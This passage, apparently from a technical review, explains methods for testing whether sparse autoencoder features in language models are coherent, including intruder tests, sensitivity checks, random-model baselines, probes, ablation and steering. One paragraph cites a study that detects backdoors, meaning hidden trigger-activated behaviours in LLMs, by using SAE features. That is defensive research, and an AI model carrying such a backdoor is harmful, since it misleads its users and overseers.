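A feature that fires on "barista" and "Kaffee" might also fire on tax law, and testing a few coffee words wouldn't show this. A sample of the feature's activations can reveal triggers we haven't thought of, whereas near misses help distinguish between labels we already have in mind.

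### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested features without using labels. They trained SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model, and gave the judge five short passages at a time. Four passages activated the same feature at similar strengths. The fifth, the intruder, activated other features but not this one. The judge had to pick out the intruder, and a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

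The researchers marked the tokens that activated the feature, along with random tokens in the intruder so that it wouldn't stand out. They judged the examples themselves and found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 features, and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with theirs at about 0.85 but were usually slightly lower.

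A high score suggests that the genuine passages have something in common, but it doesn't show that they share a single theme. For example, suppose a feature fires equally often on coffee and tax law, and the judge always picks a passage whose subject appears only once. In half of the trials, the four genuine passages either all share a subject or split two and two, so the judge finds the intruder. In the other half, three share a subject and one stands alone, so the judge has to guess between that passage and the intruder. The feature would score 75% on average, which is higher than the typical real feature's score. A feature with three equally common subjects would score 56%. The intruder test is therefore good at detecting features that mix many subjects, but it can miss those that mix two or three.

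The marks can also reveal the intruder. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports trials on a model that predicts protein structures. The judge found the intruder 48% of the time when it had a different number of marks from all the other examples, and 32% of the time otherwise. In 5.8% of trials, the supposed intruder also activated the feature somewhere, mostly when the feature was dense.

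Paulo and Belrose also used intruders that activated the same feature as the other examples, but at a different strength. If a feature only indicated whether one concept was present, its strong and weak examples should look alike. But Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak example among four very strong ones 51% of the time. It found a very strong one among weak ones only about 13% of the time, worse than guessing. The researchers conclude that most features can't be both monosemantic and simply on or off. For our coffee feature, this test might show that the strong activations are mostly on the drink and the weak ones mostly on equipment.

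Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how much a unit's activation strengths differ between concepts. Their score is 0 if the strengths have the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. On encyclopedia entries from 14 categories, the score averaged 0.405 for the individual numbers in Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors, 0.621 for the features of a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, and 0.680 for those of one with about 65,000.

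A higher score is treated as a sign of monosemanticity, but a feature with two unrelated meanings can also score highly if it fires at a different level for each. A feature that always fired at 10 on coffee and at 3 on tax law would get a perfect score for those two concepts, because a threshold between 3 and 10 would separate them completely. The score doesn't measure whether the concepts are related.

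### Does the feature fire on new examples?

Templeton and colleagues had no scalable way to measure sensitivity. They did check that the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, but for most concepts it is hard to collect a fair sample of text. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write the text instead:

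1. They collected 15 short passages that activated a feature, including the ten strongest.
2. They had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new passages with the same properties.
3. They ran the new passages through the model and recorded how many activated the feature.

GPT-4.1-mini wasn't given a label for the feature. In early trials, adding one made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many labels were too general.

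The main test used a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features. Most of the features did well, but a high label score did not guarantee that a feature would fire reliably on new passages. Of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth.

To check that the new passages were fair tests, people compared some of them with a feature's real examples without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of 62 new passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. So most of the failures, though not all, seem to come from the features. Three of the eight features with good labels and zero sensitivity may have failed because the new passages began with the target word, leaving no earlier context.

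Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from an average of 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with about a million. The researchers saw the same trend in seven types of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption, which also tends to be worse in larger dictionaries, could explain at least part of the fall.

These averages describe only features that fire fairly often and need little context. Tian and colleagues left out any feature with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and any that stopped firing on more than a tenth of its examples when they shortened the text. These two filters removed 51% of the features they sampled from the narrower SAEs and 79% from the widest. A coffee feature that fires on "mug" only after a long passage about coffee might have failed the second filter.

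The method can also miss a large gap in what a feature fires on. GPT-4.1-mini had instructions not to introduce new kinds of variation, so if none of a coffee feature's examples mentions Starbucks, the new passages probably won't either. The feature could fire on all ten passages yet never fire on Starbucks in ordinary text. Testing the feature on text that people chose for its subject, without looking at the feature, would reveal the gap.

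### Is the feature at fault, or the label?

A poor score can mean that the feature is incoherent or just that someone gave it a bad label. Kim and colleagues built DECODE to help experts tell these apart. It sorts features into five categories, which we can illustrate with coffee:

| Category | Source of the fault | A possible coffee example |
|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | none | The label "coffee and cafés" fits strong and weak activations |
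| Missed syntax | label | A feature labelled "coffee" fires on any word with "coff" |
| Missed context | label | A feature labelled "coffee" fires only in medical studies of coffee |
| Noisy activation | feature | The triggers have no pattern |
| Incoherent splitting | a pair of features | Two features divide coffee words between them with no clear rule |

An expert first compares pairs of features with similar decoder directions, looking for arbitrary splits. The expert then compares each remaining feature's activating text with labels from three language models. DECODE shows 20 examples for each feature, five from each quarter of its activation range, along with detection and fuzzing scores and a third score based on similarity of meaning. If the labels don't fit, the expert decides whether the text has a pattern the labels don't describe or no pattern at all.

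Comparing two features can reveal faults that don't show up in either one alone. One expert found a feature that fired on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Each feature's label seemed accurate until the expert compared the two.

In the case study, three experts each spent about two hours on an SAE with 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B. Each expert placed 85 to 106 features in a final category by hand, and a classifier categorized the rest based on those decisions. Across the three sets of results, 45–51% of features fell in the well-explained category and 43–46% in the noisy one. Incoherent splitting accounted for at most 57 features.

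These percentages are unreliable because they depend mostly on the classifier. To check the results, one of the researchers categorised 233 features with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Measured against this reference set, the experts had an average F1 score of 0.60–0.65 across the categories, while the classifier had 0.23–0.29. The reference set contains many hard cases, so the classifier may do better on ordinary features. Still, the study provides better evidence about how to diagnose a feature than about how many features are noisy.

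Automated scores were even worse at finding noise. Sorting features by score alone identified only 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and classified 58% of them as well explained. Scores alone are therefore a poor way to separate broad features from grab-bags.

DECODE has no category for a feature with two clear but unrelated themes, though Kim and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic features may need one. For now, an expert might call a feature that fires on both coffee and tax law noisy, even though its triggers follow two clear patterns.

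The order in which experts read the labels and examples also matters. One expert who read the suggested labels first later reversed three decisions, a problem the two who started with the examples didn't have. Another expert wanted to type in new text and see whether the feature fired, which a near-miss test would allow.

### Would a random model score as well?

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to SAEs trained on copies with random weights. If high automated interpretability scores show that an SAE has found what a model learned, the SAEs trained on the random copies should score much worse.

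In many cases, fuzzing scores didn't clearly distinguish trained models from random versions of them. The scores overlapped for the largest model, although the gap was wider in smaller models. They fell close to chance only in a control that gave a word a new random vector each time it appeared. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar result with a random copy of GPT-2.

The control suggests a likely reason. In an ordinary random model, the word "coffee" still has the same input vector every time it appears, so an SAE can easily learn a feature that fires only on that word. The label "the word coffee" would then predict the feature's activations almost perfectly, even though the model has learned nothing about coffee.

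Heap and colleagues looked for this difference by measuring the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens. A feature that fires only on "coffee" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one whose activation is spread equally over "coffee", "espresso", "latte" and "café" has 2 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. High entropy shows that a feature isn't just a detector for one word, but it doesn't show that the feature is coherent, since a feature that fires on unrelated words can have high entropy too.

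Any claim based on these scores therefore needs a random baseline. Researchers should train the same type of SAE on a randomised copy of the model, label its features in the same way, and compare the scores. For a broad coffee feature, they should also try a copy that keeps the trained word vectors and randomises everything else, as Heap and colleagues did in one version of their experiment. If an SAE trained on that copy has an equally good coffee-and-espresso feature, the cluster may come from the word vectors alone.

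Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score isn't enough to show that SAEs find something real in trained models. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing real there.

### Comparing features with trained probes

Researchers can train a linear probe to detect a concept in labelled text, then compare the probe with the feature. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues did this on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), mostly with Gemma 2 9B. They trained some probes on the model's activation vectors and others on the SAE features that differed most between the two classes in each dataset.

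They tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had other methods. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose an SAE probe for only 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the options made the average result slightly worse. SAE probes also didn't help on average when training examples were few, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

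A feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" was almost perfect at finding English sentences with the phrase "living room", with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a positive example above a negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) On French translations, its AUC was 0.64, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The label was accurate for the English text but too broad for the feature. The Llama coffee feature that works in three languages would pass this test.

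One feature identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, although its automated label was about the names of researchers and scientific authors. Anyone searching the labels for "Italy" would have missed it.

Two later studies also found that probes beat single features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial data, so the researchers know which concepts are present. Probes had an average F1 score of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts, compared with about 0.88 for the best type of SAE. Bad labels in real datasets therefore can't fully explain the gap.

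*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) compares probes with single SAE features on a protein model. For strands, a common protein structure, a probe had an F1 score of 0.82, while the best single feature had 0.51. But a probe that used all the SAE's features recovered about 97% of the ordinary probe's performance in the same part of the model. The SAE had kept most of the information but spread it over several features. The same could be true of coffee. If so, a single feature's low sensitivity wouldn't mean that the SAE had lost the concept.

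Single features did better in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), which is about detecting backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. The best feature in each of four models detected backdoored behaviour with an AUC between 0.780 and 0.868, without training on that behaviour. Methods based directly on activation vectors were less reliable across models and behaviours. Features may therefore be most useful when there are no labelled examples of the target.

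A probe can also help explain a feature's mistakes. Our invented coffee feature has an F1 score of 0.69 for "coffee and its settings". If a probe scored 0.95 on the same tokens, the model's vectors would contain information that the feature misses. If the probe also scored about 0.7, the vectors might not clearly separate those tokens from others, and the label might be grouping things that the model doesn't. But a successful probe doesn't prove the cluster is one concept, because a probe can learn to find "coffee or tax law" if people label the examples that way.

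### A checklist for a broad feature

The cheapest checks come first. The first four help to settle on a label, and the rest show how far to trust it.

| Step | What to do | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read examples from the whole activation range before looking at any label | A label that fits only the strongest examples |
| 2 | Calculate specificity for a narrow, a medium and a wide label, then read the exceptions | A label that is too narrow, or a second theme among the exceptions |
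| 3 | Run an intruder test and compare the genuine passages with one another | A grab-bag with many subjects, or with two or three if the comparison is careful |
| 4 | Predict the response to near misses, then test them in text that doesn't mention coffee earlier | Rival labels such as "hot drinks" or "words starting with 'coff'" |
| 5 | Measure sensitivity on new passages and on text that people have chosen by subject | A label that covers much more than the feature does |
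| 6 | Repeat the scoring on a randomised copy of the model | A score that a model could get without learning anything |
| 7 | Train a probe on the same labelled text | The possibility that the missed examples were absent from the model's vectors |

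## Does a broad feature have one effect inside the model?

Activation tests can show that a coffee feature fires on the drink, cafés and Starbucks, but not whether the model uses the feature the same way each time. The feature may fire on all three because training gave their vectors a common part. Later layers might still use the feature to predict the next word in a sentence about espresso but ignore it in one about Starbucks's share price.

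How strongly a feature fires is also a poor guide to its importance. Ronge and colleagues cite a comparison by Templeton's team in Claude 3 Sonnet, in which the effect of switching a feature off correlated much better with an estimate of its influence on the output than with the strength of its activation.

Ronge and colleagues therefore use a two-part standard, which they take from Freiesleben, who defines when part of a model represents a concept:

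1. The part is active when the concept occurs in the input.
2. Changing the part changes the role that the concept plays in the model's prediction.

In Freiesleben's example, a unit represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and if removing it stops the network from solving common addition problems that it could solve before.

The first condition requires only sensitivity, so a feature that fires on nearly every token would meet it for almost any concept. Templeton and colleagues set a similar pair of conditions, but their first requires specificity instead. A coffee feature needs both sensitivity and specificity, and it should also meet the second condition in every part of its cluster.

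### Why one direction can have several effects

A feature adds the same decoder direction wherever it fires, but its effect also depends on the rest of the activation vector. Suppose a coffee feature always raises the score of "espresso" by 2, which multiplies the odds of that word by about 7.4. The feature might raise the word's probability from 5% to 28% after "the barista handed her an", but only from 0.001% to 0.007% in an article about share prices, where the change would make no practical difference.

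Later layers can also combine the feature with other information. One neuron might respond to coffee together with a place and promote "tables", while another responds to coffee together with a company and promotes "shares". The feature would then have two different effects, even though its decoder direction is fixed.

### Promoted tokens as evidence

The cheapest evidence about a feature's effect is the list of tokens it promotes. To produce this list, researchers apply the model's final normalisation, which rescales a vector, to the decoder direction. They then multiply the result by the unembedding W_U, the table that the model uses to score possible next tokens:

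token scores = W_U × norm(decoder direction)

A list such as "coffee, espresso, latte" suggests a more coherent effect than a list such as "coffee, statute, Bristol". But the calculation behind the list doesn't involve any text, so it can't show whether the effect differs between text about a café and text about a brand.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested whether labels are better when based on a feature's effects on the model's output. They compared descriptions based on three kinds of evidence: the text that most activates a feature, the tokens its direction promotes, and the tokens whose scores change most when researchers turn the feature up on random prompts. Unlike the second kind, the third includes the effects of later layers.

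They tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, they steered the model with the feature and with two random ones. A judge then had to pick which of the three sets of output matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

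Across four models, descriptions based on activating text generally did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test. The gaps were sometimes 15–30 percentage points. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests. Even so, for the type of SAE that contains Llama's coffee features, the judge chose correctly at most about two-thirds of the time.

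The researchers also compared the two sorts of description by hand for 100 Gemma features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests:

| Relation between the descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| The output description is more general | 23% |
| They describe different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

One feature fires on text about business competition and promotes the idea of war. It could help the model produce "trade war" or "bidding war", so a description of the feature needs to include both what it fires on and what it promotes. The same would be true of a feature that fires on cafés and promotes "tables".

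The tokens a feature promotes can also help to find unknown inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma features that had never fired in Neuronpedia's sample and tried to activate them with text based on their outputs. This worked for 62% of the features trained on the vectors between layers, but only 9% of those trained on the output of the model's neuron layers. In 73% of the successful cases, a start-of-text marker and a single token were enough. Activating a feature with such a short input doesn't show that it fires in ordinary writing.

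### Features that detect and features that change the output

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured how closely a feature's triggers match its effects. Their input score is the share of a feature's strongest trigger tokens that are also among the 20 tokens it promotes most. For the output score, they gave the model the prompt "In my experience," and turned the feature up by ten times the strongest activation of any feature. They then took the promoted token that the model now ranked highest and measured its probability, with a small adjustment for its rank.

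In a sample of 6,800 features from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 100 from each layer, few had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third the reverse was true, and features in the layers between tended to score low on both.

A layer 8 feature illustrates the first pattern. It fires on "primary" and promotes forms of the same word, but strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. A layer 22 feature for "hair" had an input score of zero and a high output score. With moderate steering, the model wrote about a girl with messy hair, but with stronger steering it just repeated "hair".

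Arad and colleagues found that features with high input scores tend to produce words that commonly occur with their top promoted token, such as "lenses" for "contact", just as "grinder" often follows "coffee". This supports the earlier suspicion that steering Llama's general coffee feature makes the model continue as if the previous word were "coffee".

A feature can have a low input score and still be coherent. One that fires on "cup of" and promotes "coffee" could score zero because its triggers and promoted tokens are different words. Some features that seem to fire on unrelated things may also have a consistent effect, as with the neuron that supplied "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel writer.

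Arad and colleagues also tested whether the output score helps to choose features for steering. They used AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, with features from two layers of Gemma 2 9B. The score combines how well the output includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE steering, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
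| Arad and colleagues' repeat, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe the improvement over AxBench's published results as nearly threefold, but their own repeat, without selecting features, had already beaten those results. Choosing features by output score improved on that repeat by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. Asking the model for the concept still worked about twice as well.

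### Reading a feature from the weights

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, January 2026) proposed a way to study a feature's inputs and outputs without collecting activations. The method multiplies the feature's encoder row by the model's input word vectors to find which tokens should activate it, and its decoder direction by the unembedding to find which tokens it promotes. Liu and Deng applied this to SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

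In this analysis, a feature counts as "semantic" if its ten top-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors in the model, and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. The threshold for each of these three conditions is the median for a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. When scored on the tokens they promote, 24.0% of features in Gemma 2 2B, 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B and 20.8% in Llama met all three.

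These percentages aren't estimates of how many features are coherent. Moving the thresholds from the 25th to the 75th percentile reduced the Gemma figures from about 50% to 10%. The spelling condition also favours lists like "coffee, Coffee, COFFEE" over "coffee, barista, latte", so a broad feature with a clear theme could easily fail.

The depth pattern in Llama is less sensitive to the thresholds. Features with coherent promoted tokens were almost absent from the early layers but made up more than half of the last. Features that clearly recognise particular input tokens were common at first and almost disappeared after the first third of the layers. This broadly agrees with Arad and colleagues' results. The same split didn't appear in Gemma, which uses one table of word vectors for both input and output.

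Liu and Deng tested the predicted effects by switching off semantic features in eight layers of Gemma 2 9B and eight layers of Llama. They tested each feature on the text that activated it most and compared it with a control feature that fired on the same token and had a decoder direction of nearly the same length, but failed all three conditions.

Switching off the semantic feature changed the score of its top promoted token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Switching off the control changed that token's score by 0.02 to 0.13. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs.

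This is good evidence that promoted tokens predict a real effect, but the comparison favours the semantic features because there was no reason to expect the control to affect another feature's top token. The semantic features still had a much larger effect when the change was measured across all possible next tokens, which avoids this problem. But the researchers matched only the lengths of the decoder directions, not how strongly the features fired. Each semantic feature was at its peak, while its control might have been firing weakly and so adding much less to the vector.

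The choice of text matters more for a broad feature. The text that most activates a coffee feature is probably about the drink, so testing the feature on that text wouldn't show what it does in a passage about a café or a brand.

Liu and Deng also looked for effects that a list of tokens can't show. Attention compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token to determine how much information to take from each. Liu and Deng classed 54% of features in Gemma 2 9B as strongly directing a token's query towards a few targets, compared with 10% in Llama. They suggest Llama's wider dictionary may partly explain the difference, because feature splitting can divide this role among several features.

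Switching off features with strong predicted effects on queries or keys changed attention more than switching off control features did in at least 88% of pairs in every layer tested. A coffee feature might similarly help the model find the drink that "it" refers to, without making any coffee words more likely. But the method covers only the next layer's attention, so it would miss effects in later layers.

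### Switching a coffee feature off in each context

Switching a feature off, or ablation, is the most direct test of what it contributes. Ronge and colleagues call it the gold standard, but none of these studies applied it separately to each part of a coffee cluster. The test could work like this:

1. Collect passages about the drink, cafés, brands and appliances in which the feature fires at similar strength.
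2. Set the feature to zero in each passage and leave everything else unchanged, including the part of the vector that the SAE fails to rebuild.
3. Measure how the probabilities of the next tokens change, and whether the word that actually comes next becomes less likely.
4. Repeat the test with a control feature that adds a vector of the same length at the same token.

The following results are predictions, not findings:

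| Unfinished passage | If the feature is coherent | If it is a grab-bag |
|---|---|---|
| "The barista handed her an" | "espresso" becomes less likely | "espresso" becomes less likely |
| "The café on the corner roasts its own" | "coffee" and "beans" become less likely | little or no change |
| "Starbucks raised the price of its" | "coffee" and "lattes" become less likely | little change, or a change unrelated to coffee |

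A feature could also have a consistent effect in text about cafés and a different effect in text about drinks. It would then have two related functions, even if one label described everything that activates it.

Changes in token scores alone are not enough to tell whether a broad feature has one effect inside the model. The direct part of these changes comes from the feature's decoder direction, so it is much the same in every passage, even for a feature that fires on both coffee and tax law. The probability of the correct next word is a better measure because it shows whether the feature helps the model in a given passage.

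Ronge and colleagues ran the nearest existing test, on the "exposure" feature in photography and chemistry. But they steered with a negative coefficient instead of ablating the feature. Subtracting a feature's vector can change the output even where the feature isn't active. This might explain why the model stopped recommending protective glasses in a passage that didn't mention exposure. If the feature wasn't active there, ablation would have changed nothing.

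If ablating the coffee feature has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because the Starbucks feature may already supply the coffee direction, or several features may produce the effect together. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. In its experiments, choosing features only by how well their activations correlated with a behaviour wasn't the best way to steer it. Features that pointed in a similar direction to a trained probe tended to steer about equally well, which suggests that including split features could help. Researchers should therefore also ablate the coffee feature's closest neighbours before concluding that the model doesn't use it.

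### Golden Gate Claude

In the best-known steering demonstration, in May 2024, Anthropic briefly let the public use a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* explains that the model's answers began to focus on the bridge. Willison (2024) reported in a blog post, also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, that when he asked for names for a pet pelican, the model's first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

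The demonstration clearly showed that a feature can change a model's behaviour, but not what the feature does at its usual strength or whether the model needs it to write about the bridge. It also didn't test each part of the feature's range, so an answer about the bridge doesn't show what the feature's weak activations on other landmarks contribute. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes such experiments as qualitative checks with promising results, which led the researchers to a hypothesis about steering.

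### When steering is misleading

Strong steering can create activation vectors that the model would rarely or never produce on its own. Suppose the coffee feature normally adds 2 units to a vector, and the rest of the vector has a length of 10 and is at right angles to it. Later layers rescale the whole vector to a roughly fixed length before using it, so a larger coffee component shrinks the rest. The rest is normally 98% as long as the whole vector, but only 45% as long if steering raises the feature's contribution to 20. This leaves the model with a much weaker signal about the rest of the text, which may be why strong steering often ends in repetition.

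A safe range for steering coefficients is hard to choose. Ronge and colleagues report that Anthropic tested 29 features and found that coefficients between −5 and 5 had little effect on the model's general abilities. They object that a feature might pass this test because steering it hardly changes anything.

The same steering coefficient can also have different effects in different layers. Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best in Llama's middle layers and had little effect in later ones, whereas Arad and colleagues found most of their effective features in Gemma's later layers. Besides using different models, the two studies set steering strength differently. Arad and colleagues adjusted it to the activations at each layer, while Ronge and colleagues used fixed coefficients. Activations tend to be larger in deeper layers, so steering with a fixed coefficient may be relatively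 weak there.

If steering a feature produces a fluent answer about coffee, that doesn't prove the model normally uses the feature to represent coffee. Suppose later layers respond to a coffee direction, and the word "coffee" adds 1 unit along it. A feature for mornings has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with that direction. At its usual activation of 1, the feature adds only 0.2 units. If steering raises the activation to 10, it adds 2 units, twice as much as the word itself, and the model may start writing about coffee.

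A fairer test would stay within the feature's normal range. Researchers could measure how strongly the feature fires on a real sentence about coffee, then add it at the same strength while the model reads a neutral passage. They could compare the effect with what happens when they switch the feature off in the original sentence.
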